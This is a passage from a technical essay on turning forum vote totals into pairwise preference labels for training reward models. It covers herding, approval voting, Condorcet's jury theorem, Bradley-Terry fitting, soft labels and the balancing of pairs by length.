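| Community | Raw score | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
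| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Code Golf Meta | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.26 means 63%. If GPT-4o's ratings were correct, the adjustment would therefore reduce wrong labels in the politics community from 46% to 37%. The older model accounts for about three quarters of that improvement. On Code Golf Meta, raw scores did best. These figures include near-ties, so pairs that pass a score threshold might be in the same order more often.

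The method makes many errors even under ideal conditions. In a test on simulated votes that followed the researchers' own model, its ranking for the politics data had a correlation of 0.49 with the true quality ranking, which means it put about 74% of pairs in the right order. Ranking by raw scores gave a correlation of 0.38, or 69% of pairs.

The measures used to check the votes are also weaker than they look. GPT-4o rated both the comments' sentiment and the answers' helpfulness, and the prompt told it to consider the comments when rating an answer. The two measures are therefore not independent of each other or of the community that voted. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and agreement with it is not the same as agreement with people who compare two answers.

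The method also has to assume that length is the only feature that affects both an answer's standing and the next vote. It omits author reputation, although Dev and colleagues found that gold badges affected votes. If well-known authors get more upvotes at every stage, the model's estimates of quality will include the effect of their reputation.

A more basic limit of Counterfactual Voting Adjustment is that it doesn't account for readers who didn't vote. Suppose 3% of readers upvote A and 0.3% downvote it, while 1% upvote B and 0.1% downvote it. Upvotes outnumber downvotes 10 to 1 for both answers, so apart from the penalty the model gives them the same quality. In the count model, A leads by log 3 = 1.10 because three times as many readers upvote it. The position term in Counterfactual Voting Adjustment corrects for how position affects whether votes are up or down. Stoddard's corrects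 for how position affects the number of votes, which is where most of the bias occurs, especially on sites where nearly all votes are positive.

### Vote histories on each platform

None of these corrections works on a dataset that contains only final scores. Lee and colleagues expected reconstructing a whole history from its final state to be intractable, because a small early mistake leads to an entirely different sequence of ranks.

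StackExchange's public data dump has enough information for the two models that use vote order, since a builder can replay the votes and reconstruct the default ranking before each one. The dump does not record whether a voter used that ranking or came from a search engine. Liu, Wang and Lee removed the votes an answer received after the asker accepted it, because the site has changed several times how it displays accepted answers.

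They kept only questions with at least five answers besides the accepted one. This is a severe restriction, since the Mathematics site had 1.4 answers per question and Super User 1.5 in the data that Dev and colleagues used. The results therefore provide little evidence about typical threads, where two answers may have a handful of votes between them and too little history to estimate a separate quality for each.

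Reddit does not publish individual votes, so Stoddard had to record running totals every ten minutes for about two weeks and then correct them for vote fuzzing. Reddit removed the separate upvote and downvote totals in 2014, so repeated snapshots now show only the change in the net score. Five upvotes and five downvotes in the same interval look the same as no votes. A builder could still fit a rough model to live threads, but not to SHP and similar datasets.

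### Snowballing after the time filter

The time filter often used on Reddit data accounts for the earlier answer's extra exposure but not for herding. Suppose B is posted first and gets 100 upvotes. A is equally good but arrives later and would normally get 92. If a lucky early upvote raises A's total by 25%, as in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, A finishes with 115. The filter keeps the pair and labels A as preferred. A got more votes per reader, but some readers voted for it because of the score displayed beside it.

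Without the lucky vote, A would have lost and the filter would have dropped the pair. Among equally good answers, the filter therefore selects pairs where the later answer was lucky or the earlier one unlucky. A score threshold doesn't reliably remove these pairs. If B instead gets a stray early downvote and loses 37.4% of its score, A wins 92 to about 63. The lead is 32% of A's votes, so the pair passes both LitBench's time filter and its 25% threshold.

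## Treating many voters as one rater

Even if a builder corrects for posting time, page position and herding, so that every vote is one reader's independent opinion, each pair of answers still has two vote totals. The builder turns these into a single label, as if one person had read both answers and picked the one with more votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, each label represents one person's choice, so deriving the label from vote totals changes both how often an answer wins and what a win means.

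### What a majority does to the quality gap

Labels based on vote totals exaggerate the quality gap, as in the earlier example with 50 upvotes, and the exaggeration grows with the number of votes. In the table, each vote again goes to A with probability 0.6, so the true gap is 0.41.

| Total votes | Chance that A leads | Odds for A | Quality gap implied by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
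| 5 | 0.68 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 5.5 to 1 | 1.71 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 47 to 1 | 3.85 |

Readers' opinions are the same in every row, but the implied gap rises from 0.4 to nearly 4 as traffic grows. When the true gap is small, taking the majority multiplies it by roughly 0.8 times the square root of the number of votes. With 10,001 votes, if each vote has a 52% chance of going to A, then A comes out ahead 99.997% of the time. That implies a gap of about 10, when the true gap is 0.08.

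As with the time filter, the answers keep their order, but the odds no longer multiply along a chain. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with 60% of individual votes. Under Bradley-Terry, A then beats C with 69%. If the majority of 25 votes decides each pair, A beats B at 5.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. Bradley-Terry would then predict that A beats C at 30 to 1, but the actual odds are 45 to 1.

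This matters because a reward model trains on many threads at once. The same mild difference in opinion produces nearly unanimous labels in a busy forum and labels close to 50/50 in a quiet one. The reward model can detect the subject from the text, so it will probably learn to score answers further apart on popular subjects than on obscure ones.

### The jury theorem and its conditions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, used the same arithmetic to argue for trusting majorities. He considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each voter independently has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

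For Condorcet, the rise from 0.60 to 0.98 is desirable because it reflects growing confidence that the majority has found the right option. But a Bradley-Terry gap should reflect how often people would choose A, which doesn't change when more of them vote.

The independence condition is also hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. If a popular manual contains a mistake, thousands of readers may separately upvote the answer that repeats it. Voters also influence one another directly through herding.

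Suppose that on 80% of questions each voter has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, but on the other 20% a widespread misconception lowers the chance to 30%. A single voter is right 62% of the time, and the majority of a huge crowd is right only 80% of the time, because it is almost always wrong when the misconception applies. If the voters' errors were fully independent, a huge crowd with the same individual accuracy would be right nearly 100% of the time.

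Larger crowds can even do worse if the newcomers know less. Three specialists who are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority 97% of the time. If 22 visitors who are only guessing join the vote, that falls to 69%. A thread that reaches a site's front page may draw less informed voters like these, while its larger vote total makes the label look more reliable.

### Upvotes are approvals, not choices

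So far, each vote has counted as a choice between A and B, but readers upvote answers one at a time. Suppose 100 people read both answers. Sixty like both and slightly prefer B, while the other 40 like only A. If they upvote everything they like, A gets 100 upvotes and B gets 60. If they have to pick one, B wins by 60 to 40. The upvotes imply a quality gap of log(100 / 60) = 0.51 in A's favour, while the head-to-head choices imply one of log(60 / 40) = 0.41 in B's favour.

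A score threshold may not detect this error. The score ratio of 1.67 passes both the 30% rule of Rosset and colleagues and LitBench's 25% threshold. The lead is also too large to attribute to chance, with a z of 39 / √160, or 3.1. More readers with the same tastes would only increase z.

Political scientists have studied this kind of result in approval voting, which resembles upvoting. Each voter may vote for any number of candidates, and the one with the most votes wins. Political scientists often compare election methods by whether they elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every rival in a two-way vote. In *Approval Voting* (1978), Brams and Fishburn proved that approval voting elects the Condorcet winner if all voters have dichotomous preferences, meaning that each voter divides the candidates into a better group and a worse group and is indifferent between candidates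 in the same group.

With two answers, a reader who upvotes both adds one vote to each total, and a reader who upvotes neither adds nothing, so only readers who upvote exactly one answer affect the lead. If the other readers are all indifferent between the two answers, the lead equals the margin in a head-to-head vote. The 60 readers in the example break this condition because they like both answers but prefer B.

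When preferences are finer than that, the result depends on how much each reader must like an option before upvoting it. If the 60 readers had upvoted only their favourite, B would have won by 60 to 40. *Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections* (Fishburn and Brams, 1981) showed that when people vote sincerely, approval voting can always elect the Condorcet winner but is not guaranteed to.

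Approval voting can elect a candidate who would lose to every rival in a head-to-head vote. *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (Brams and Sanver, 2005) gives an example in which three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone approves only of their favourite, A wins with three votes, although four of the seven voters prefer both B and C to A. A dataset built from these votes would label A as preferred to B and to C, and a majority of the voters would disagree with both labels.

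In real threads, the preferences of readers who don't vote can outweigh those of readers who do. Suppose 1,000 people read both answers, 30 upvote only A, 20 upvote only B and 950 upvote neither. A leads by 30 to 20, so the label favors A. But if 52% of the 950 would pick B when asked, B would win a head-to-head vote among all 1,000 readers by 514 to 486, reversing the label.

Brams and Sanver don't regard disagreement with head-to-head majorities as a fault. They point out that a ranking doesn't show whether a voter finds only the first choice acceptable or everything but the last, and they argue that acceptability should take priority. In the example with 100 readers, everyone likes A, while 40 dislike B. A developer who wants a language model to give answers that few users object to could reasonably prefer A.

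This is a good argument for approval as a training target, but it doesn't turn approval into a head-to-head preference. It also works better for elections than for threads, because in Brams and Sanver's model every voter approves of at least one candidate, whereas most readers of a thread upvote nothing. Those readers may have disliked both answers, liked both but not bothered to vote, or never scrolled down to the second one.

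### One reward number for readers who disagree

Paid comparisons also combine many people's opinions into one number per answer, but by a different rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the label. They proved that when annotators disagree, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

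*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, when the loss is at its minimum, the rewards put answers in the same order as their average win rates. At the minimum, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so it must also have a higher actual average.

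The proof assumes unlimited labels and lets each answer take any reward. A real reward model computes every reward from the same parameters, which can change how the answers rank. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for simple linear reward models in which an answer that every annotator prefers to another gets the lower reward.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* is useful for comparing paid labels with votes. Suppose 21 people rank four answers to one question as follows:

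- 3 people: A, B, C, D
- 5 people: A, C, B, D
- 7 people: B, D, C, A
- 6 people: C, B, D, A

The order a reward model learns depends on how the builder turns these opinions into labels. For the table, we assume that the builder uses all six pairs equally often and adds a small penalty to keep the rewards finite.

| Source of each label | Learned order, best first |
|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | B, C, A, D |
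| A majority of all 21 people | C, B, D, A |
| Vote totals, if everyone upvotes one favourite | A, B, C, D |
| Vote totals, if everyone upvotes two favourites | B, C, A, D |

C is the Condorcet winner and beats B by 11 to 10. A reward model trained on individual labels still ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to D while only 14 people prefer C to D. B wins an average of 70% of comparisons against its opponents, and C wins 60%. If each pair is labeled by majority vote before training, the reward model instead ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take majority votes this way and discard the size of the majority as noise.

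If each person upvotes only one answer, A can finish first in vote totals even though 13 of the 21 people rank it last. The Borda theorem still applies to the training step, but an answer's win rate is now the share of other answers it outscores, so the learned order is the order of the scores. The website had already combined readers' opinions by something close to approval voting, so the theorem doesn't show that a reward model trained on votes learns the readers' Borda ranking.

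Vote totals also hide contradictions between majorities. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even if each person's own ranking is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows, provided their preferences are general enough. Scores can never form a cycle because they are numbers, so a dataset made from them will appear to support the Bradley-Terry assumption of one quality number per answer, regardless of the readers' actual preferences.

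The same paper reports a more favourable result: Bradley-Terry training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. A vote-derived dataset also has one label per pair, but the label comes from vote totals rather than an individual evaluator. At best, the guarantee means that the reward model ranks each pair in the same order as the vote totals, which may not be the order most readers would choose.

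Votes may have one advantage over forced choices. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their labels to mention the grant less, even though poorer students benefit far more from the information than the others do from not seeing it.

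Suppose 1,000 people read two answers on a forum, and only A mentions the grant. The 800 richer readers mildly prefer B, and 2% of them upvote it. The 200 poorer readers need A, and 20% of them upvote it. A wins by 40 upvotes to 16, although B would win by 800 to 200 if every reader had to choose. The upvotes reflect how strongly people feel, which a forced choice leaves out. But they also give extra weight to any group that votes often, such as fans of a particular product. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

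Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of values instead of a single reward. In one version the model predicts a mean m and a spread s for each answer, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((mA - mB) / √(sA² + sB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher, A wins 76% of the time when both spreads are 1, but only 62% when A's spread is 3. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic data in which some labels were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when they mixed the two. The method had detected the conflict without being told which labels were which.

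A method that relies on contradictory labels would detect much less in vote data than in individual annotators' labels. If 100 annotators compare two answers and 60 choose A, the dataset contains 60 labels for A and 40 for B. A thread in which A gets 60 upvotes and B gets 40 contributes a single label for A, the same as a unanimous thread would. Disagreement then shows up only when similar answers win in some threads and lose in others. Soft labels, which a later section covers, keep more of this information.

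More recent proposals make the voting rule explicit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes training losses that approximate rules that elect Condorcet winners. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines personalised reward models with a separate voting rule, so the developer can decide how to settle disagreements. Vote totals don't contain enough information for either approach, because electing Condorcet winners requires head-to-head majorities and training a personalised reward model requires records of which judgments came from the same person.

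According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator isn't enough to tell whether a population is indifferent between two answers or evenly split into opposing camps. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of annotator. Vote totals have the same ambiguity. If two answers have 50 upvotes each, the same 50 people may have upvoted both, or two separate groups of 50 may each have upvoted one.

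### Questions with a right answer

Vote totals are easier to defend when disagreement comes from mistakes. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* distinguishes between objective tasks, where each item has a correct label, and subjective tasks, where people can validly disagree. In the paper's example, 90% of raters would say one Reddit post breaks a community's rules, and 60% would say another does. The first post breaks the rules more if that is a matter of opinion, but if it is a matter of fact, both posts may break them, and the second is just harder to judge.

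How to interpret a 60-to-40 split between two answers depends on the question. If voters are choosing which command deletes a file, at most one group is right, and the majority of many independent voters is more reliable than a single voter, as long as voters are right more often than wrong. If they are choosing the better of two short stories, neither group is mistaken, and the reward model should predict the split, including the 40% who prefer the other story.

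The paper also uses the term equanimity, which means that a mistake does the same harm on a borderline item as on an obvious one. Equanimity holds for medicine doses, because a wrong dose can injure a patient whether or not most readers would have spotted the mistake. It fails for the stories, since choosing a story that 49% of readers prefer disappoints far fewer people than choosing one that 5% prefer. Hard labels from vote totals suit objective tasks with equanimity because they give every error the same weight.

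For subjective tasks, the paper recommends scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results. If 60% of people prefer A, a classifier that always picks A agrees with a random person 60% of the time. Its score against a panel's majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows, although it predicts individual choices no better.

The paper is about evaluation rather than training, but the same problem affects a reward model's predictions. Suppose a reward model has learned from 101-vote totals that A beats B 98% of the time. If 60% of individual people choose A, the model's average Bradley-Terry loss on their choices is about 1.6. The correct prediction of 60% has a loss of 0.67, and even a model that gives both answers the same reward has a loss of only 0.69.

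A majority can be unreliable even on objective tasks. The paper proves that no fixed panel size always gives a classifier the score it would get against the truth. In some cases, a three-person panel ranks two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly. The paper recommends using the truth directly when it is available. For some programming questions, a builder can find it by running the code in each answer.

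Many threads are partly objective and partly subjective. An answer about fixing a dripping tap can be wrong, but readers also vote for clear writing and a friendly tone. If one answer would make the leak worse and most voters can tell, the vote total gives a good label. If both answers would fix the tap, the vote is mostly about style, and a 60-to-40 split is better treated as a difference in taste. The scores look the same in both cases, so a builder has to check the answers, or at least treat factual forums differently from forums for stories and personal advice.

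## Choosing pairs within a thread and fitting the model

A thread with n answers yields up to n(n-1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for 3 answers and 1,225 for 50. According to Stanford, the number of comments per Reddit post follows a Pareto distribution, so most posts have few comments and a few have very many. If a builder keeps every pair, the few large threads can supply most of the training data.

### Caps, repeated texts and splits

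The table compares different caps on the number of randomly chosen pairs per thread. It uses an invented dataset of 1,000 threads, of which 900 have 3 answers, 90 have 10 and 10 have 50.

| Cap | Total pairs | Share from the ten largest threads | Average appearances of each answer in a thread of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,000 | 64% | 49 |
| 10 | 3,700 | 2.7% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1.6% | 0.2 |
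| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.04 |

Any of these caps stops the largest threads from dominating. Caps of 5 and 10 give similar results here because nine threads in ten have only 3 pairs. A cap of 1 gives every thread equal weight but discards two thirds of the pairs from the small threads.

Dropping pairs loses less information than you would expect from their number. In a ranking of 50 answers, the 49 comparisons between neighbours determine the other 1,176 labels, but the Bradley-Terry loss treats all 1,225 as independent evidence. If a lucky early vote lifts an answer from last place to first, 49 labels change together. Only a cap of one pair per thread, which Askell and colleagues used, removes this dependence within threads.

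Instead of using a cap, Rosset and colleagues sampled questions uniformly at random so that posts with many answers would not dominate. They put all the pairs from a question into the same training batch. A builder can also divide each pair's loss by the number of pairs in its thread, which gives every thread the same total weight without discarding any pairs.

Stanford also recommends training for fewer epochs (passes through the data), because a reward model can memorise repeated texts, and cites earlier advice to use only one. But the model can see the same text many times in one epoch if the text appears in many pairs. Without a cap, an answer in a thread of 50 appears 49 times per epoch. The LitBench training set has 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories, so each story appears about 1.7 times on average.

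The evidence on how many epochs to train for is mixed. Rosset and colleagues stopped just short of one epoch to avoid overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one epoch worked better than longer training for a reward model with 72 billion parameters. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues found that two epochs of Bradley-Terry training gave better accuracy than three on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but three gave better results on a separate benchmark.

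Repeated texts also affect the test set. Stanford assigned whole posts to training, validation or test in the proportions 90%, 5% and 5%, so no post appears in more than one of them. The shares of pairs differ slightly from these proportions because threads vary in size. In the history subreddit, for example, only 3.2% of the pairs are in the validation set. Splitting individual pairs at random would give exact proportions, but a model could then do well on the test by memorizing answers from training. It is easy to split pairs this way by accident with *StackExchange Paired*, because its builders shuffled all the pairs. If a question has 10 pairs and someone takes a random 5% of the file as a test set, practically every test pair from that question has another pair from the same question in training.

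### Balancing length

Longer stories won 65.25% of the pairs in LitBench. To balance the dataset, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by length difference and removed pairs until the histogram was symmetric. For example, if 300 winners were about 200 words longer than the losers and 160 were about 200 words shorter, they would delete 140 of the 300. Only 34.75% of winners were not longer, so balancing can keep at most about twice that share, or 70% of the pairs.

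Whether this removes bias or useful signal depends on why longer stories win. Suppose, for simplicity, that the builder keeps the same fraction of longer winners at every length difference. That fraction is 34.75 / 65.25, or 53%, and keeping only that many lowers the log-odds that the longer story wins by 0.63 in every pair.

If readers give text extra votes just for being longer, and this bonus is worth 0.63, balancing removes the bonus and leaves the quality gap. But suppose length has no effect of its own, and longer stories win because their plots are better developed. Before balancing, two equally good stories of different lengths would each win half their contests. After balancing, the longer one would win only 35%. The reward model would then learn to raise scores for plot development and lower them for length, even though readers had no objection to length.

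LitBench's test set can't distinguish these explanations, because Fein and colleagues balanced it in the same way. A model that learned an unjustified penalty for length would also do well on it. Asking readers to choose between a story and a padded version of it would measure the effect of length alone.

Rosset and colleagues controlled for length by adding pairs in which the losing answer was written for a related question. They chose highly upvoted answers more often. These off-topic answers have much the same length and style as good answers, so the model has to rank them by how well they fit the question. The original vote pairs are unchanged, so any length bias in them remains.

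### Why the data contain no cycles

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states the exact condition for one quality number per item to fit the data. The log-odds that one item in a pair beats the other must add up to zero around every cycle, such as from A to B to C and back to A.

A researcher can test this condition with repeated head-to-head comparisons. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Simulations that assumed one score per model averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore doesn't fully describe those votes, though the misfit is small.

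Pairs made from vote totals always pass the same test. For answers with 30, 20 and 10 upvotes, the log-odds calculated from the totals are log(30/20) = 0.41, log(20/10) = 0.69 and log(10/30) = -1.10, which add up to zero. The sum is always zero, whatever readers think, because each answer's total is a numerator once and a denominator once. Hard labels taken from scores can't form a cycle either, and score thresholds and time filters can't create one because they only delete pairs.

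Counting votes from a common start is an exception, because each pair then has its own counting period and the results can form a cycle. Suppose A and B get 30 and 10 upvotes after B is posted but before C is, and A, B and C get 5, 12 and 8 afterwards. Then A beats B by 35 to 22, B beats C by 12 to 8, and C beats A by 8 to 5. Such a cycle could come from chance or a changing audience as well as from inconsistent majorities.

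### Missing links and infinite gaps

The labels never compare answers to different questions. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that when the comparisons split into unconnected groups, no amount of data can rank an item in one group against an item in another. For example, the labels for a physics question with only excellent answers can be identical to those for a baking question with only poor answers. A builder therefore shouldn't apply one cut-off, such as a reward of at least 2, to answers from different questions.

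Rosset and colleagues' off-topic answers don't solve this problem. The model scores an off-topic answer as a response to the new question, so the comparison is still within one question.

Within each thread, there is also no unique finite fit if a builder gives every answer its own free quality number and fits these numbers to hard labels. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives Ford's 1957 condition for such a fit. If we draw an arrow from each winner to the answer it beat, it must be possible to get from any answer to any other by following the arrows. The condition fails in a thread because the top answer never loses, so no arrow leads to it. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the result as estimated probabilities of 0 or 1, which correspond to infinite quality gaps.

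Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove a related result for any dataset whose labels always follow one underlying reward. The Bradley-Terry loss then only pushes each winner further above its loser, and if nothing bounds the rewards, the best-fitting rewards are infinitely far apart. In vote data, the displayed score replaces the underlying reward, so the loss pushes apart answers with scores of 101 and 100 just as it does answers with scores of 1,000 and 10.

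In practice, the reward gaps stay finite partly because a reward model calculates every reward from features of the text instead of fitting a separate number for each answer, and similar features win in some threads and lose in others. If answers that cite a source beat those that don't in 70% of threads, the model can fit a gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 for citing a source. This gap measures how consistently one type of answer wins across threads, not how strongly readers of any one thread preferred the winner.

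Regularisation and early stopping also affect the gap between fitted scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons between software agents' attempts at a task, includes a penalty on squared scores. As an illustration, adding λ(rA² + rB²) to the loss for one hard label for A over B gives an optimal gap of about 1.6 when λ = 0.1 and 3.4 when λ = 0.01. The smaller penalty roughly doubles the apparent strength of the preference without any new votes. Early stopping similarly makes the gap depend on how long the model trains.

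### Keeping the strength of the vote

A soft label keeps some of the information that a hard label discards. If A has a upvotes and B has b, the label is s = a/(a+b), and the loss is

loss = -s × log sigmoid(rA - rB) - (1 - s) × log sigmoid(rB - rA).

For 30 upvotes against 20, s is 0.6 and the loss is smallest at a gap of log(30/20) = 0.41. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this kind of training as adjusting the model's win probabilities until they match the observed win rates. Under the count model with equal exposure, the label estimates the chance that a single vote goes to A, so it avoids the exaggeration from treating a majority as one rater. The fit is finite as long as both answers have upvotes.

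If one answer has 40 upvotes and the other has 0, the soft label is 1 and the gap is infinite again. Adding one imaginary upvote to each answer lowers the label to 41/42 and the gap to 3.7. Reddit's extra point already makes this correction if there are no downvotes. For example, 3 upvotes against 1 give a label of 0.75 from the raw counts but 4/6 = 0.67 from the scores. The builder should therefore keep the extra point here, but subtract it in the evidence calculation for a score threshold.

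Soft labels are more sensitive than hard labels to errors in the counts. In the earlier example where a lead of 120 to 12 came entirely from exposure, the label is 0.91 even though the approval rates are equal. An exposure term in the loss can correct this only if the builder can estimate exposure. Net scores cause a similar error. In the earlier example with 100 downvotes on each answer, the net scores of 30 and 20 give a label of 0.6, while the upvotes give 0.52.

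Soft labels also don't correct for selection by outcome. In the earlier example with 50 upvotes and a minimum score ratio of 2, the filter keeps A's wins only when A has at least 34 upvotes. The label for those wins is therefore at least 0.68, which gives a gap of at least 0.75 when the true gap is 0.41. With soft labels, a builder has little reason to set a high threshold, because close pairs no longer count as clear wins.

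Soft labels are the same for 3 upvotes against 2 as for 300 against 200. To reflect the difference in evidence, a builder can multiply each pair's loss by its number of votes, so these pairs get weights of 5 and 500. This treats each vote as a separate comparison, which is right if votes are independent. If herding gives the votes on a pair a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

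independent ones. With ρ = 0.02, the weights become 4.6 and 46, and no pair can exceed 50. Without such a limit, weighting by votes lets busy threads dominate again even after a cap on pairs. Weighting hard labels doesn't have the same effect as using soft labels, because a heavily weighted hard label still favours an unlimited gap.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn the weights instead of setting them by hand. Their method calculates how changing each pair's weight would affect the trained model's loss on a small, trusted target set, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. With 155,577 pairs from Chatbot Arena and a target set about science, mathematics and coding, it cut the loss on held-out pairs by 15% compared with equal weights. The weights can also be a function of each pair's features. For vote data, these features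 could include the number of votes and the posting delay. The builder would still need reliable head-to-head comparisons for the target set.

Another option is the margin loss of Rosset and colleagues, which is zero once the model's gap reaches log10(v1 / v2) for v1 upvotes against v2. For 30 against 20 this margin is 0.18. The Bradley-Terry gap for the same votes is 0.41, because it uses the natural logarithm, which is 2.3 times as large. Reading the margin as a Bradley-Terry gap would give A a 54% chance of winning instead of 60%. The margin is also only a minimum, so the loss doesn't reduce the model's gap when it is too large.

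These margins have a finite solution within a thread, unlike hard labels in the Bradley-Terry loss, because setting each reward to log10 of the answer's upvotes meets every margin exactly. If the builder instead puts the margin m inside the Bradley-Terry loss, as -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected - m), the gap between the two rewards can again grow without limit. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a later proposal for margins that vary between pairs, also argues that a reward model should learn the distance between two responses as well as their order.

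Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of preference strengths. It groups comparable pairs, ranks the pairs in each group from strongest to weakest preference, and adds an artificial last item with a gap of 0. The model's gaps then have to explain this ranking. For two pairs with gaps g1 and g2, where the labels indicate that the preference in pair 1 is stronger, the probability of the ranking is

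[exp(g1) / (exp(g1) + exp(g2) + 1)] × [exp(g2) / (exp(g2) + 1)].

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is 1.15 if the gaps are 1 and 0.5, and 1.49 if they are 0.5 and 1, which puts the strengths in the wrong order. When a group has only one pair, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

For vote data, a builder could group pairs from the same community with similar traffic and posting delays, then rank the pairs in each group by score ratio. Exposure would need to be comparable only within each group. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on paid comparisons, with four annotators for each pair. Using agreement between annotators to measure preference strength raised performance on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. The annotators' own ratings of strength added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and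 response times worked poorly. Vote shares resemble agreement between annotators, but each annotator had compared both answers, which voters may not have done.

| Method | What it records for 30 against 20, and for 300 against 200 | Assumption about exposure | Zero or negative net scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | A wins both | Unequal exposure doesn't change which answer leads | Usable |
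| Soft label | 0.6 for both | Equal, or the builder knows the ratio | Not usable without an adjustment |
| Soft label weighted by votes | 0.6 with weights of 50 and 500 | Same as for soft labels, but errors in busy threads count more | Not usable without an adjustment |
| Margin of Rosset and colleagues | 0.18 for both | Equal, or the builder knows the ratio | Not usable |
| Strength ranked within groups | The pair's place in its group | Similar exposure ratios within a group | Usable if the builder ranks by score difference |

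For a Reddit dataset with few downvotes and roughly equal exposure, soft labels with limited weights follow the count model most closely. If exposure is very uneven and the builder can't estimate it, ranking within groups is safer, because soft labels would misrepresent differences in exposure as strength of preference.

### What the fit learns when Bradley-Terry is wrong

Developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model to any set of labels, even ones that no set of quality numbers could have produced. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves two theorems about this.

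One theorem covers when the model is correct. Suppose that, for each question, the data collector draws the chosen answer and the rejected answer independently of each other. The Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, and an answer's quality number is

r = log(probability of being drawn as the chosen answer / probability of being drawn as the rejected answer).

Conversely, any win probabilities that fit the model could have come from independent draws like these. Vote pairs aren't drawn independently. In the earlier thread with 150, 120, 95 and 12 upvotes, if the rejected answer has 120, the chosen answer must have 150. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Bradley-Terry suits vote data. Pukdee and colleagues describe a strong violation, in which the chosen response is made by editing the rejected one. Later answers that correct or extend earlier ones are similar, and the time filter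 favours them.

The other theorem describes the fit when the model is wrong. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the Bradley-Terry loss is the average, over the pairs compared, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and fitted win probabilities. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Pairs compared more often count more in this average, so caps, filters and sampling rules affect which pairs the model fits less accurately.

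More data doesn't remove these errors. In a simulation with 131,072 labels, Pukdee and colleagues found that the win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was correct and 6.6 points when it was not.

The compromise can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and the better item in each pair wins most of the comparisons. The log-odds are small for A over B and for A over C, but five times as large for B over C. With equal numbers of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large lead over C raises its estimated quality. Xing attributes such differences in log-odds to evaluators paying more attention to some comparisons than to others.

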